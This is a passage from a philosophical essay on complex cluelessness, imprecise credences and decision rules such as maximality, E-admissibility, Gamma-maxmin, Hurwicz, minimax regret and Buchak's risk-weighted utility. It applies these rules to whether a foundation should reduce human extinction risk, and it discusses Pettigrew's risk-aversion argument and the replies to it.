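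Greaves then describes a kind of case that indifference can't handle, which she calls complex cluelessness. In these cases, we have some reasons to think that one action will systematically have better long-run effects, other reasons to think that the alternative will, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's main example is the distribution of bednets against malaria. Charity evaluators count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But saving children also affects the size of the population, directly and through the number of children that parents go on to have. Some people argue that the world has too many people and others that it has too few. The effects of population size could be larger than the benefit to the children themselves, and could be good or bad. Foreign donors' clinics may also make governments less inclined to provide health care.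 The arguments that the world is overpopulated rest on different evidence from the arguments that it is underpopulated and have different weak points, so the two sides aren't symmetrical. Greaves sees no plausible principle that would require a credence of one half whenever the arguments on both sides are inconclusive.

The value of the future fits this description well, because we have plenty of relevant evidence and it conflicts. The hope that our descendants will reflect carefully and become kinder depends on claims about moral psychology and growing knowledge, while the fear that they'll be indifferent to sentient digital workers depends on claims about economics and consciousness, so the two arguments are not mirror images. *Axiological Cluelessness* borrows Greaves's idea of matching stories and holds that for every utopia there is an equally plausible dystopia. That would be right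 if we knew as little about the future as we do about the old lady's great-grandchildren.

The probability that indifference assigns to a good future also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. It is two thirds if the possibilities are "people flourish", "people are content but mediocre" and "suffering predominates", but a quarter if they are "good overall", "bad because of animals", "bad because of digital minds" and "bad because of human misery". Neither list seems more natural than a simple division into good and bad.

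A sceptic might accept all of this and still want a single number. On the standard Bayesian view, a rational person settles on a credence however they can and uses it to calculate expected values. Two people with the same evidence may settle on different credences and reach different conclusions about what to do, but neither faces any special obstacle to acting or has a rational basis for feeling uneasy. Greaves calls this the sceptical response and allows that it "may in the end be the correct one".

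She explores an alternative because the unease seems to point to something deeper. Many people drawn to effective altruism give less, or nothing, because they can't tell whether their donations do good in the long run. On the alternative view, when the evidence doesn't favour one probability function over certain others, a rational person keeps them all in the credal set. The philosopher James Joyce calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence". Elga quotes this remark in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* and uses a pair of bets to argue for the opposite view.

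Greaves doesn't claim to have settled the matter. She points out that people also face good arguments on both sides, with no agreed way to weigh them, when they decide whether to have children, which job to take or whether to go to war. Most people make these choices with a little discomfort and move on. So either donors are too troubled by their cluelessness, or it comes from something other than conflicting reasons.

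### What a small bonus reveals

"I have no idea" can express a credence of exactly one half or a range around it. A small advantage, which philosophers call a mild sweetening, settles the choice in the first case but need not in the second, as we saw with the benefit to people alive today. In the old story, Buridan's ass starves between two equally good piles of hay, and one extra straw would have saved it. But an extra $10 in salary usually won't settle the choice for someone torn between two very different careers.

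A large enough bonus for funding the project would make the foundation's whole range positive. The bonus would have to be larger than 0.002, which is a fifth of what the project would be worth if a good future were certain. If the foundation's credence were exactly one half, a bonus of one extra life saved would be enough.

So when people say they have no idea whether the future will be good, we can ask them if one extra life saved would settle whether to prevent extinction. Anyone who answers no but claims a credence of one half is being inconsistent. Some people will answer yes, and the test gives them no reason to change their minds.

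### Considerations nobody has thought of

So far we have considered only arguments we already know about. Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) gives a further argument for wide ranges, based on unawareness, meaning that we have never conceived of some outcomes that bear on a choice, or have conceived of them only in outline. "Humanity settles other planets" covers a huge number of possible histories, some wonderful and some terrible, and nobody can list them, let alone give each a probability.

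Unawareness does little harm in ordinary life. We understand sandwiches well enough to be confident that eating one won't kill us in some unknown way, and we have eaten many safely. We have no such understanding or track record for effects on the largest scale. Greaves and MacAskill themselves imagine someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future, and who might have backed the violent spread of Christianity and would probably never have thought of promoting science. More recently, people who wanted to reduce suffering have discovered in turn that farmed animals outnumber humans, that wild animals vastly outnumber farmed ones, and that future beings could outnumber them all. Each of these discoveries could reverse an earlier judgement about whether some project did good, and it would be surprising if there were no more to come.

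DiGiovanni argues that not knowing which way the unknown considerations point doesn't entitle us to assume that they cancel out and add nothing to the expected value. The case differs from that of the old lady's unknown descendants because we didn't arrive at our present list of considerations by random sampling. People notice what interests them, what their friends discuss and what supports projects they already like, so the considerations they have missed may differ systematically from the ones they have found. If most of those who study extinction hope to prevent it, they may have overlooked more reasons against preventing it than reasons for it. They may also have worked so hard to correct for this that the error now runs the other way. These are two specific suspicions about how people think, with different evidence behind them, so this is again a case of complex cluelessness.

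Suppose the known considerations supported a precise credence of 0.6, which would make the foundation's project worth +0.002. If the unknown considerations add exactly zero in expectation, the project is still worth +0.002. If we can say only that they add between −0.005 and +0.005, the total lies between −0.003 and +0.007, so it could be negative or positive.

In *What determines membership of the representor in the UEV model?*, an online exchange about this argument, a questioner raised an example of Joyce's. An urn holds coins of many different biases, and for every coin that favours grey to some degree, another favours black to the same degree. Someone draws a coin and tosses it. The coin's bias could be almost anything, but the urn is symmetrical, so the right credence in grey is exactly one half. The questioner asked DiGiovanni why we shouldn't treat unknown considerations the same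 way. DiGiovanni agrees about the urn, but replies that we can have general reasons to think a set of possibilities is lopsided even if we can't name any two members that fail to match.

That seems right, but it doesn't show how lopsided the set might be. The questioner also asked whether suspicions about biased thinking justify only a range no wider than the effect such biases could plausibly have. If so, a project with a large enough expected benefit on the known considerations could still have positive expected value across the whole range. The argument from unawareness supports using a range, but it supports one that includes zero only if the unknown considerations could be as weighty as the known ones. The history of reversals makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

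### The coin that becomes less certain

One objection to ranges, from the philosopher Roger White, doesn't involve ethics. We can adapt his example to the future. An oracle knows whether the long-run future will be good. She takes a fair coin, writes the true answer ("good" or "bad") on the heads side and the false answer on the tails side, and paints over the original markings. Before the toss, your credence in heads is one half. She tosses the coin, and it lands with "good" face up.

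The coin has now landed heads if and only if the future will be good, so you should have the same credence in both. If your credence in a good future was a range from 0.4 to 0.7, your credence in heads spreads from exactly 0.5 to that whole range. If "bad" had landed face up, it would have spread to a range from 0.3 to 0.6. Philosophers call this widening dilation. You knew in advance that either word would leave you with a vaguer opinion about the toss of a fair coin. White finds this absurd. He thinks your credence in heads should stay at one half, in which case your credence in a good future must be one half too, in line with the precise answer.

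Joyce has two replies. A known chance should fix your credence only while you have no other evidence about the outcome, and seeing the word gives you such evidence, because it ties the toss to the value of the future. The two widened states also differ in a way that the ranges alone don't show. Take one function in the credal set, on which the probability of a good future is x. On that function, the probability of heads becomes x if "good" lands face up and 1 − x if "bad" does. Each word has a probability of one half, so the average is

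½x + ½(1 − x) = ½.

Every function therefore still assigns heads a probability of one half before the toss, and if a function's probability for heads rises after one word, it would have fallen after the other.

These replies answer the charge of incoherence. A person with a precise credence of 0.7 in a good future would raise their credence in heads from 0.5 to 0.7 on seeing "good", so precise credences can also move someone away from a known chance. It is still strange that evidence can predictably make an opinion less definite, and people who think learning should always make our views more definite will count this against ranges. But White's argument is strongest for propositions about which we have no evidence either way, where a credence of one half is attractive anyway. It is weaker for the value of the future, where the evidence is plentiful and conflicting.

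### Precise but fragile

Lewis, in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, agrees with Greaves that there is a deeper problem, but doesn't think that ranges explain it. He explains it instead by the fragility of a single best guess, meaning that the guess would probably change a lot with further thought. For example, Lewis would expect his credence that economic growth in poor countries is good for the far future to shift after an hour, a week or a decade of work. A credence of one half that a fair coin will land heads is resilient, because no amount of thinking would change it.

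On this account, cluelessness is simple when further thought is hopeless, as with working out which movement of your hand will prevent a hurricane, and complex when further thought might help. The unease that Greaves describes is then a sign that we should think harder. Someone who spends months measuring how many deaths bednets prevent, and five minutes on how a larger population affects the long-run future, has misdirected their attention, even if every number they wrote down was reasonable.

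Fragility and imprecision both make a person reluctant to act on a small advantage while there is still time to think. They differ when the person has to choose immediately. Lewis writes that if he were forced at gunpoint to choose between two charities, he shouldn't flip a coin, because even a poorly educated guess is enough to decide the matter when there is nothing else to go on. Someone whose range spans the break-even point would say that the guess is one more piece of evidence, and that it may be too weak to settle the choice.

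Lewis's evidence that such guesses are worth something comes from forecasting. In December 2017, he knew almost nothing about the politics of the other 27 EU member states, but he estimated a 10% chance that one of them would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. None did, which gave him a Brier score of 0.02. This score measures a forecast's squared error, so lower is better, and always answering 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. Across all his forecasts, Lewis scored about 0.23, while the median forecaster on the same questions scored about 0.32. Rounding forecasts into broad bands makes them less accurate, especially for the best forecasters, which suggests that at least some of the extra precision is informative. Lewis argues that a person who refused to give a number because politics is complicated would have passed up good bets.

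This is good evidence against very wide ranges on political questions a year ahead, but weaker evidence against ranges in general. Someone whose credence in a referendum ran from 5% to 20% would have accepted the same bet at even odds. It's also unclear how much we can learn from the record about forecasting the far future. Lewis admits that nobody can check forecasts of long-run consequences, but says they involve similar reasoning, with long chains of uncertain inference, several interacting considerations, and perhaps something important that everyone has missed. But political forecasters learn from questions that resolve and can usually start from the frequency of similar events, so their success may not give us a reason to trust the same method where there is no feedback. Tetlock's experts did little better than chance on forecasts only five years ahead.

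Philosophers measure the accuracy of single-number credences with "strictly proper" scoring rules, such as the Brier score, under which people always expect their own credence to score better than any other. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, use an earlier theorem to show that no such rule exists for imprecise credences. They conclude that Joyce can't consistently hold both that accuracy is what makes credences rational and that credences may be imprecise. Defenders of ranges therefore have to appeal to something besides accuracy, such as fidelity to the evidence, and they can't use accuracy scores to decide how wide a range should be.

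### Are the ends of the range any less arbitrary?

If it is arbitrary to say 0.55, it seems just as arbitrary to say "from 0.4 to 0.7", because anyone who gives a range has to defend two numbers instead of one. They would have to explain, for example, why the range isn't 0.39 to 0.72.

DiGiovanni concedes that the endpoints are arbitrary but thinks that a single number adds a further arbitrary step, because it narrows our opinion more than the evidence supports. Whether the remaining arbitrariness matters depends on where the endpoints lie. If the lower end of the foundation's range could be anything from 0.38 to 0.42, the choice makes no difference, because all these values are below the break-even credence of 0.5. If it could be anything from 0.48 to 0.52, the choice decides whether the functions in the set agree. A single credence close to 0.5 raises the same difficulty, but a small change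 has a more drastic effect. Moving it from 0.51 to 0.49 turns a project worth doing into a harmful one, while moving the lower end of a range by the same amount turns agreement into disagreement.

The exact endpoints of a range may be only a mathematical convenience. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, suggests treating imprecise credences as a case of vagueness. There is no exact height at which "tall" begins to apply, yet some people are clearly tall and others clearly aren't. Similarly, 0.55 might clearly belong to a person's range, 0.05 might clearly not, and there may be no fact about whether 0.39 does. On this view the range doesn't need exact endpoints, but the point at which the functions stop agreeing can also be vague.

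Another option is to let functions belong to the credal set to different degrees. Lewis thinks people do have opinions of this kind. He might accept that the chance of rain tomorrow could be 0.05 or 0.7 and still find one more reasonable than the other. A set that treats all its members alike loses that information and allows a single eccentric function to block a conclusion that all the others support. But Lewis also notes that we could use the degrees of membership as weights, take an average and end up with a single number after all.

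In the running example, equal weights across the range from 0.4 to 0.7 give an average credence of 0.55, and the project is worth +0.001. If the weights rise steadily from zero at the bottom of the range, the average is 0.6 and the project is worth +0.002. If they fall steadily to zero at the top, the average is 0.5 and the project is worth nothing. Anyone who couldn't justify a credence of 0.55 will have trouble justifying one of these patterns of weights over the others. Defenders of ranges conclude that averaging only replaces an arbitrary choice of credence with an arbitrary choice of weights. Lewis can answer that some patterns are more reasonable than others, and that an imperfect weighting is better than none. Both can be right if our sense of what is plausible is good enough to rule out extreme values but too coarse to produce a precise average.

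A related proposal is that the evidence supports one exact number, but we can't tell which. Greaves mentions this in a footnote as the more orthodox way to think about such cases. It would explain our hesitation without ranges, but it requires a fact about exactly how probable a good future is, given everything humanity knows in a particular year. It's easy to believe in such a fact for an urn with a known number of marbles, but it isn't clear what would make one number correct for the next million years.

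### What would fix the width?

The hard question for anyone who accepts a range is how wide it should be. The questioner in the exchange with DiGiovanni proposed two standards. Under the permissive standard, the credal set includes every probability function that the evidence and our principles of reasoning don't rule out. The demanding standard includes a function only if some actual consideration supports weighing the evidence as that function does.

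The permissive standard makes ranges very wide. Little that we know strictly rules out a credence of 0.05 in a good future, or one of 0.95. A range that wide would leave open whether the foundation's project has positive or negative expected value, even if a bad future were only a tenth as bad as a good one is good, which puts the break-even credence at 0.09. The standard also admits stubborn functions, which hardly respond to evidence. Lewis gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. If your credence in heads starts as the whole range from 0 to 1, then after any number of tosses some function in the set will still give almost any answer, so the range never narrows. Lewis thinks it would be ad hoc to exclude the stubborn functions merely because they are inconvenient.

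The demanding standard gives narrower ranges, but it needs an account of what counts as support. A published argument that most future minds will suffer presumably supports a low credence. It is less clear whether a vague suspicion does, or the fact that past generations were wrong about so much. DiGiovanni doesn't fully accept either standard and says that nobody, including those who prefer single numbers, has a complete theory of how to set credences. For now, he advises reasoning as if looking for a single number, and including all the candidates in the range whenever the choice among them seems arbitrary.

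Two careful people could follow that advice and reach different ranges. One might find any choice among values from 0.4 to 0.7 arbitrary. The other might think the arguments from growing knowledge and moral reflection are just strong enough to exclude everything below 0.51. Their opinions about the future are nearly the same, but in the running example every credence in the second person's range favours preventing extinction, while not every credence in the first person's range does. Lewis observes that we can't introspect clearly enough to know which of several similar ranges is our own, and philosophers have no accepted theory of evidence for working out which we ought to have.

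## What do the decision rules say about reducing extinction risk?

People who share the same credal set can still disagree about whether the foundation should fund its project, because they may use different decision rules. The differences are clearest if the foundation can do more than fund the project or leave its money idle. Suppose it could also lower the chance of survival by as much as the project would raise it. Nearly every moral view forbids this for reasons that the model leaves out. We include this option because some rules rank the other two differently when it is available, and because anyone who adopts a rule should know whether it would favour raising the risk.

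The probability of survival is 0.81 if the foundation reduces the risk, 0.80 if it does nothing and 0.79 if it raises the risk. With V = W = 1, survival is worth 2p − 1, which ranges from −0.2 at p = 0.4 to +0.4 at p = 0.7. The expected value of each option is its probability of survival multiplied by the value of survival.

| Option | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the risk | −0.162 | 0 | +0.324 |
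| Do nothing | −0.160 | 0 | +0.320 |
| Raise the risk | −0.158 | 0 | +0.316 |

Reducing the risk is best when p is above one half, and raising it is best when p is below one half. Doing nothing is never better than both. E_P(a) is the expected value of option a under the probability function P.

### Maximality and E-admissibility

Under maximality, an option a is permissible if and only if no alternative b has E_P(b) > E_P(a) for every P in the credal set. The forum question *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities decision* tentatively traces the rule to the economist Amartya Sen. In the running example, no option has a higher expected value than another under every probability function in the set, so all three are permissible. *A note against the maximality rule* describes a choice with the same structure, in which someone can support, oppose or ignore a pause in AI development,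 and their probability that a pause would reduce existential risk is a range from 0.45 to 0.65.

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) derives the rule from the view that a person prefers a to b exactly when a has the higher expected value on every function, and is indifferent exactly when the two have equal expected value on every function. On this view, the foundation neither prefers any of its options to another nor regards them as equally good. Mogensen finds maximality attractive mainly because it doesn't create a preference where the functions disagree.

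Maximality still forbids a project if another raises the probability of survival by the same amount and has an additional benefit. For example, if two projects both raise it to 0.81 and only one has a side benefit of 0.0001, maximality forbids the other. But it can't rank a project that raises the probability to 0.82 above one that raises it to 0.81, because the difference in expected value, 0.01 × (2p − 1), is negative on some functions.

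E-admissibility is stricter. It permits an option a if and only if at least one P in the credal set gives E_P(a) ≥ E_P(b) for every alternative b. Mogensen calls this the liberal rule, and the philosopher Isaac Levi developed the approach behind it in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* and later work. Reducing the risk is permissible because it is best at p = 0.7, and raising the risk is permissible because it is best at p = 0.4. Doing nothing is permissible only if the set contains a probability function with p = 0.5, where all three options tie.

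If the set contains every value from 0.4 to 0.7, it contains one half, so the foundation may leave the risk alone. But if the foundation built its set from the opinions of ten advisers, none of whom said exactly 0.5, it may raise or lower the risk but may not leave it alone. Tiny side benefits matter too. If idle money would do 0.0001 units of good, doing nothing is best for any p between 0.495 and 0.505. If the project to reduce the risk has that side benefit instead, doing nothing isn't best at any p.

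The ten advisers also illustrate an objection to E-admissibility that Mogensen raises. If the foundation could only do nothing or reduce the risk, doing nothing would be permissible, because it is better at p = 0.4. It would also be permissible if the only alternative were raising the risk, because it is better at p = 0.7. With all three options available, E-admissibility forbids doing nothing, even though the option itself hasn't changed. The rule therefore can't be derived from a fixed set of preferences between pairs of options. Maximality avoids this problem, but it permits an option that no function ranks first. That fault seems minor in this example, since no function ranks doing nothing last either, and someone torn between two opposed views might reasonably settle on it.

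### The worst-case rule

Some people want a rule that gives more guidance. The worst-case rule selects the option a whose lowest value of E_P(a) across the credal set is highest. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave it its best-known formal defence, and much of the literature calls it Gamma-maxmin. The lowest values are −0.162 for reducing the risk, −0.160 for doing nothing and −0.158 for raising the risk, so the rule requires the foundation to raise the risk.

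This happens because all three options do worst on the same function, the one with p = 0.4, so the foundation has to act as if 0.4 were its precise credence. The rule doesn't favour preventing extinction, even though it focuses on the worst case, because extinction isn't the worst outcome in this model and survival exposes the world to a bad future.

This result is easy to miss if we measure each option by the change it makes, because the worst-case rule then seems to require inaction. Relative to doing nothing, reducing the risk changes expected value by between −0.002 and +0.004, and raising the risk changes it by between −0.004 and +0.002. Doing nothing changes it by zero, which is the highest of the three minimums.

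The expected value of doing nothing is −0.160 on one function and +0.320 on another, so subtracting it from every option's expected value changes which function is worst for which option. After the subtraction, raising the risk does worst at p = 0.7 instead of p = 0.4. Subtracting the same constant on every function would not have this effect. Maximality and E-admissibility are unaffected by either subtraction, because they compare options only within a single function. The worst-case rule compares values across functions, so it has to be applied to the full value of each option.

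The same difficulty affects the model's other zero, the value of extinction. We set it to zero on every function, but the world humans would leave behind might be much worse on some functions than on others. Suppose that the function with p = 0.7 represents hope about humanity that rests partly on a grim view of nature, and that the world without humans has a value of −1 on that function. We then have to add −1 to each of the function's figures, which makes reducing the risk worth −0.676, doing nothing −0.680 and raising the risk −0.684. These are now the lowest values in the set, so the worst-case rule requires the foundation to reduce the risk, even though its views about what survival would add haven't changed. To apply the rule properly, we would need to know how the value of everything else in the universe varies across the credal set.

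Mogensen has two other objections. One is that the rule is too pessimistic, since rationality may permit people to act as if the worst estimate were correct but surely doesn't require it. The other comes from the philosopher Brian Weatherson, who showed that the rule can make people prefer one option now even though they would prefer the other whatever they learned.

The oracle's coin from the previous section gives an example. Before the toss, a bet that pays 1 on heads has an expected value of 0.5 on every credence function, so a follower of the worst-case rule prefers it to a guaranteed 0.45. Once the coin lands, the credence in heads widens, and the bet's worst expected value falls to 0.4 if the coin shows "good" and to 0.3 if it shows "bad". In both cases the follower now prefers the guaranteed 0.45, and could have predicted this before the toss.

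### Hurwicz, regret and averaging

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between the worst case and the best. A person sets a weight α between 0 and 1 and chooses the option with the highest value of

α × (lowest E_P(a)) + (1 − α) × (highest E_P(a)).

In the running example, an option with survival probability s scores s × (0.4 − 0.6α). If α is below two thirds, the bracket is positive and the foundation must reduce the risk. If α is above two thirds, the bracket is negative and the foundation must raise the risk. At exactly two thirds, all three options tie.

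It isn't clear what would make one weight correct. *Epistemic risk and permissive rationality (part I)* (2020) uses a more general version of the rule, with a separate weight for every case from the best to the worst, to choose the credences a person should start with. It treats the weights as attitudes to risk, and holds that many different attitudes are permissible. If that is also true here, two foundations with identical beliefs could have opposite obligations without either being mistaken. In this example, the rule also amounts to acting on a single credence of 0.7 − 0.3α. The foundation's evidence alone doesn't determine that number, because α depends on the foundation's attitude to risk.

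Both Hurwicz's rule and the worst-case rule depend entirely on the ends of the range. If the bottom of the range were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the critical weight would fall from two thirds to one half. But as we saw, there may be no fact about exactly where the range ends. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* raises this problem for maximality when a single outlying function is all that prevents agreement. The problem seems even worse for rules that consider only the extremes.

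Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage made prominent, requires choosing the option whose largest regret across the set of functions is smallest. An option's regret on a function is the gap between its expected value and that of the best option available. If the foundation can only reduce the risk or do nothing, reducing the risk has a regret of 0.002 at p = 0.4 and none at p = 0.7, while doing nothing has no regret at p = 0.4 and a regret of 0.004 at p = 0.7. The rule therefore requires the foundation to reduce the risk, because the range extends further above one half than below it.

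This verdict changes if we add the third option, raising the risk. That option would be best at p = 0.4, so the regret of reducing the risk there doubles to 0.004, and reducing the risk ties with doing nothing. If we add a fourth option that lowers survival to 0.78, the largest regret is 0.006 for reducing the risk and still 0.004 for doing nothing, so the rule requires doing nothing. The case for reducing the risk therefore weakens as the foundation becomes able to do more harm to humanity's chance of survival. That seems backwards, since an option nobody intends to take shouldn't affect the choice between the others.

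The remaining approach is to average the functions. Equal weights give the earlier credence of 0.55. The three options are then worth 0.081, 0.080 and 0.079, so the foundation must reduce the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that someone who decides by such an average no longer has genuinely imprecise credences.

### Can permissibility itself be indeterminate?

All of these rules classify each option as either permissible or impermissible. The philosopher Susanna Rinard rejects this two-way classification in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*. She proposes that an option is determinately permissible if it is permissible on every function in the set, and determinately impermissible if it is impermissible on every function. If it is permissible on only some functions, its permissibility is indeterminate.

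*Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (Rinard 2013) treats each function in the credal set as one way of making a vague state of belief precise. This is the "supervaluating" that Greaves and MacAskill mention, worked out as a decision theory. Reducing the risk is permissible for the foundation on some of these functions but not on others, so it is indeterminate whether reducing it is permissible. The same is true of raising the risk. Doing nothing is permissible only at p = 0.5, so its status is indeterminate if the set contains that value, and it is determinately impermissible otherwise.

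Mogensen points out that maximality differs from Rinard's view, though the two can look alike. Under maximality, if even one function disagrees, "the foundation prefers reducing the risk to doing nothing" is plainly false and both options are plainly permissible. On Rinard's view, there may be no fact about whether the foundation is acting permissibly, whichever option it picks. Rinard's view seems truer to the experience of someone who thinks survival might matter enormously but can't tell whether it would be good or bad, though it is less helpful to a foundation that has to make a decision.

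### The verdicts compared

| Rule | Reduce the risk | Do nothing | Raise the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| E-admissibility | Permissible | Permissible only if some function has p = 0.5 | Permissible |
| Worst-case rule | Forbidden | Forbidden | Required |
| Hurwicz, α below 2/3 | Required | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Hurwicz, α above 2/3 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Required |
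| Minimax regret, three options | Permissible (tie) | Permissible (tie) | Forbidden |
| Minimax regret, first two options only | Required | Forbidden | Not available |
| Equal-weight average | Required | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Rinard's view | Indeterminate | Indeterminate, or forbidden if no function has p = 0.5 | Indeterminate |

The beliefs and values are the same in every row, but the verdict on reducing extinction risk can be required, permissible, indeterminate or forbidden, depending on the decision rule. So anyone who argues from "we can't give a precise probability that the future will be good" to a conclusion about extinction needs a decision rule as a premise, and has to defend it.

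One could try to choose between the rules by testing them on cases where people have firmer intuitions. The best-known case uses the earlier urn of thirty red marbles and sixty blue or yellow ones. People first choose whether to win a prize for drawing red or for drawing blue, and then whether to win it for drawing "red or yellow" or for drawing "blue or yellow". Many prefer red in the first choice and "blue or yellow" in the second, because they know those chances exactly (1/3 and 2/3). The economist Daniel Ellsberg used this pattern against standard decision theory. No single probability function supports both preferences, because the first implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies the reverse.

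The worst-case rule requires the Ellsberg pattern, because the lowest expected value is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". Maximality permits the pattern, but Bradley (2019), in *A counterexample to three imprecise decision theories*, shows that Rinard's view makes it determinately impermissible as a stable pair of strict preferences. Mogensen makes a similar complaint about E-admissibility, and averaging also rules the pattern out because it leaves only one probability function. Bradley concedes that a defender of these rules could call the pattern irrational, but warns that people often cite it as a reason to accept imprecise credences.

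Hurwicz's rule produces the Ellsberg pattern if α is above one half. An α between one half and two thirds makes someone cautious about the urn but still requires them to reduce extinction risk. So caution about unknown probabilities isn't enough by itself to decide against preventing extinction; the result depends on the degree of caution and on how far the range of credences extends below the break-even credence. The rules also differ in how they handle a series of choices, which a later section covers.

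### Risk aversion with precise probabilities

Pettigrew concludes that reducing extinction risk is forbidden, using a single probability function rather than imprecise credences. Pettigrew gets this result by changing how people weigh risky outcomes. He accepts that the project to prevent extinction has positive expected value in the four-future model described earlier, but doubts that people must choose whatever maximises expected value.

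Pettigrew motivates the doubt with the example of a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. She can go to a nature reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or to one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has the higher expected value, by 50 to 49, but going to the first seems quite rational.

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that allows this, called risk-weighted expected utility. In ordinary expected value, the weight of an outcome is its probability. In Buchak's theory, the weight is

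R(probability of an outcome at least this good) − R(probability of a better one),

where R is a function that represents the person's attitude to risk. If R(x) = x, the weight is just the probability. If R(x) = x^k and k is greater than 1, bad outcomes get more weight than their probability and good outcomes get less. With k = 1.5, Sheila would rather be sure of 36 species than take an even chance of 100, and Pettigrew regards risk aversion of about this degree as moderate.

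In Pettigrew's model, the long happy future has a probability of 10^-5 and the long miserable one 10^-7. With k = 1.5, the happy future gets a weight of (10^-5)^1.5, or about 3.2 × 10^-8, and the miserable one gets 1 − (1 − 10^-7)^1.5, or about 1.5 × 10^-7. So the happy future is a hundred times more probable but has only about a fifth of the weight. Preventing extinction raises both probabilities in proportion, which adds more weight to the miserable future than to the happy one. With these figures, preventing extinction becomes harmful once k exceeds about 1.41. A moderately risk-averse person should then prefer an imaginary charity, the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a painless end to humanity.

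The result holds when k is at least 1.5, whatever the initial probability of extinction, including Toby Ord's estimate of one in six. It is more sensitive to how good the possible futures are assumed to be. At k = 1.5, it reverses if the best future is between two and three times better than Pettigrew assumes, which might be true if art and science have value of their own.

Risk aversion has a milder effect in the running example, where the probabilities aren't tiny. If the foundation has a single credence and uses Buchak's theory, the credence at which preventing extinction becomes worthwhile rises from 0.50 to about 0.55 with k = 1.5, and to about 0.59 with k = 2. Both figures lie inside the range from 0.4 to 0.7, so a risk-averse foundation with that range still couldn't tell which side of the break-even point it was on, and would need a rule for imprecise credences.

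Pettigrew also argues that people who aren't risk-averse themselves should choose as if they were. In Pettigrew's example, the leader of eight roped climbers has to decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. She knows that three are cautious enough to want to turn back and that five would go on. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, and concludes that when a choice could harm other people, we should combine their attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the cautious ones. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too. On this principle, hastening extinction would therefore be the right choice for everyone who accepts the longtermist's values. Pettigrew doesn't endorse that conclusion, and says that many will take it as a refutation of the premises.

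### Replies to Pettigrew

In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2022) argues that this last step doesn't respect people's attitudes to risk. Suppose two people each have a welfare of 5, and we could instead toss a coin to decide which of them gets 11 and which gets 0. Both are risk-averse, with k = 2, so each values the toss at only 11 × 0.5^2 = 2.75 and would refuse it. But Pettigrew's method adds up welfare within each outcome before applying the attitude to risk. The total rises from 10 to 11 however the coin lands, so the method recommends the toss against both people's wishes.

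Pettigrew anticipated cases like this and replied that any plausible theory will prefer a guaranteed increase in total welfare if total welfare is all that matters. Mogensen accepts that a utilitarian can say this, but denies that the utilitarian can also claim to defer to the people affected. Deferring to them would mean working out what the gamble is worth to each person and then adding up those values. This can't be done when the choice affects who will exist, because a person who might never be born has no level of welfare in outcomes where they don't exist. Mogensen considers changing the procedure to evaluate each possible population separately first, but shows that this version can count against an option merely because one more person with a life worth living would exist in one outcome.

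*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh 2024) describes a related problem. A woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties, who is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy and will grow up cautious about risk. Or she can wait until her thirties and have a different child, who is certain to be moderately satisfied and will grow up to love risk. The cautious child's attitude to risk favours waiting and the other child's favours the earlier gamble, so if she defers to whichever child will exist, either choice is wrong once she has made it. Policies that affect extinction determine the identities of nearly everyone in the far future, so this problem is hard to avoid when choosing between them.

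They also explain the climbers example more simply. The leader should turn back because people shouldn't impose serious risks of harm on others without their consent. This principle explains why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if the doctor doesn't know how cautious the patient is.

Neither of these replies helps a person who is risk-averse on their own account. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that anyone who wants to make a long miserable future less likely does better to shift its probability to good or middling futures than to extinction, whatever their attitude to risk. Working against permanent tyranny or factory farming might do that. Realistic ways of hastening extinction, such as building weapons for a great war, would probably also make a miserable future more likely, because humanity might survive them in a worse state.

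Kowalczyk and Venkatesh concede that risk aversion weakens one common reason for keeping humanity going, which is that our descendants could prevent disasters elsewhere. In their example, two planets will both become utopias, with a probability of 70%, or both become dystopias. Humanity can die out now or wait, with an even chance of becoming able to prevent the other civilisation too. With k = 2 and each planet worth 100 or −100, dying out now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5. So on Buchak's theory, a risk-averse person who thinks the gamble isn't worth taking on any planet should still refuse the chance to stop it on the second one. They find this puzzling, but leave open whether it is a good enough reason to reject the theory.

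Their practical answer also applies to the worst-case rule. Suppose the foundation could leave the probability of survival at 0.80 and raise the probability of a good future by 0.01 on every function. The expected value would then be 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016 higher than that of doing nothing, whatever p is. The new option is worth −0.144 at p = 0.4 and +0.336 at p = 0.7, and it beats all three original options on every function in the set, so every rule in the table would require it. It is hard to find a project that we can be confident has this effect, because the conflicting evidence that makes it hard to say whether the future will be good also makes it hard to say what would improve it.

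## How far does Mogensen's argument reach?

Under maximality, the foundation may choose any of its options on extinction, because none beats another on every function in the credal set. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen argues that the rule has the same effect on a more ordinary decision, the choice between two charities.

The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children, at an average cost of about $7,500. One of them, Miles Scott, finished treatment for leukaemia in 2013 and spent a day as Batman's sidekick in San Francisco, where thousands of people lined the streets. The day cost the city about $105,000, which two donors covered. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for bednets that cost around $4.50 each to buy and distribute, and in 2018 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that it saved a young child's life for every $4,500 or so. At that rate, $105,000 could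 have saved about 23 children.

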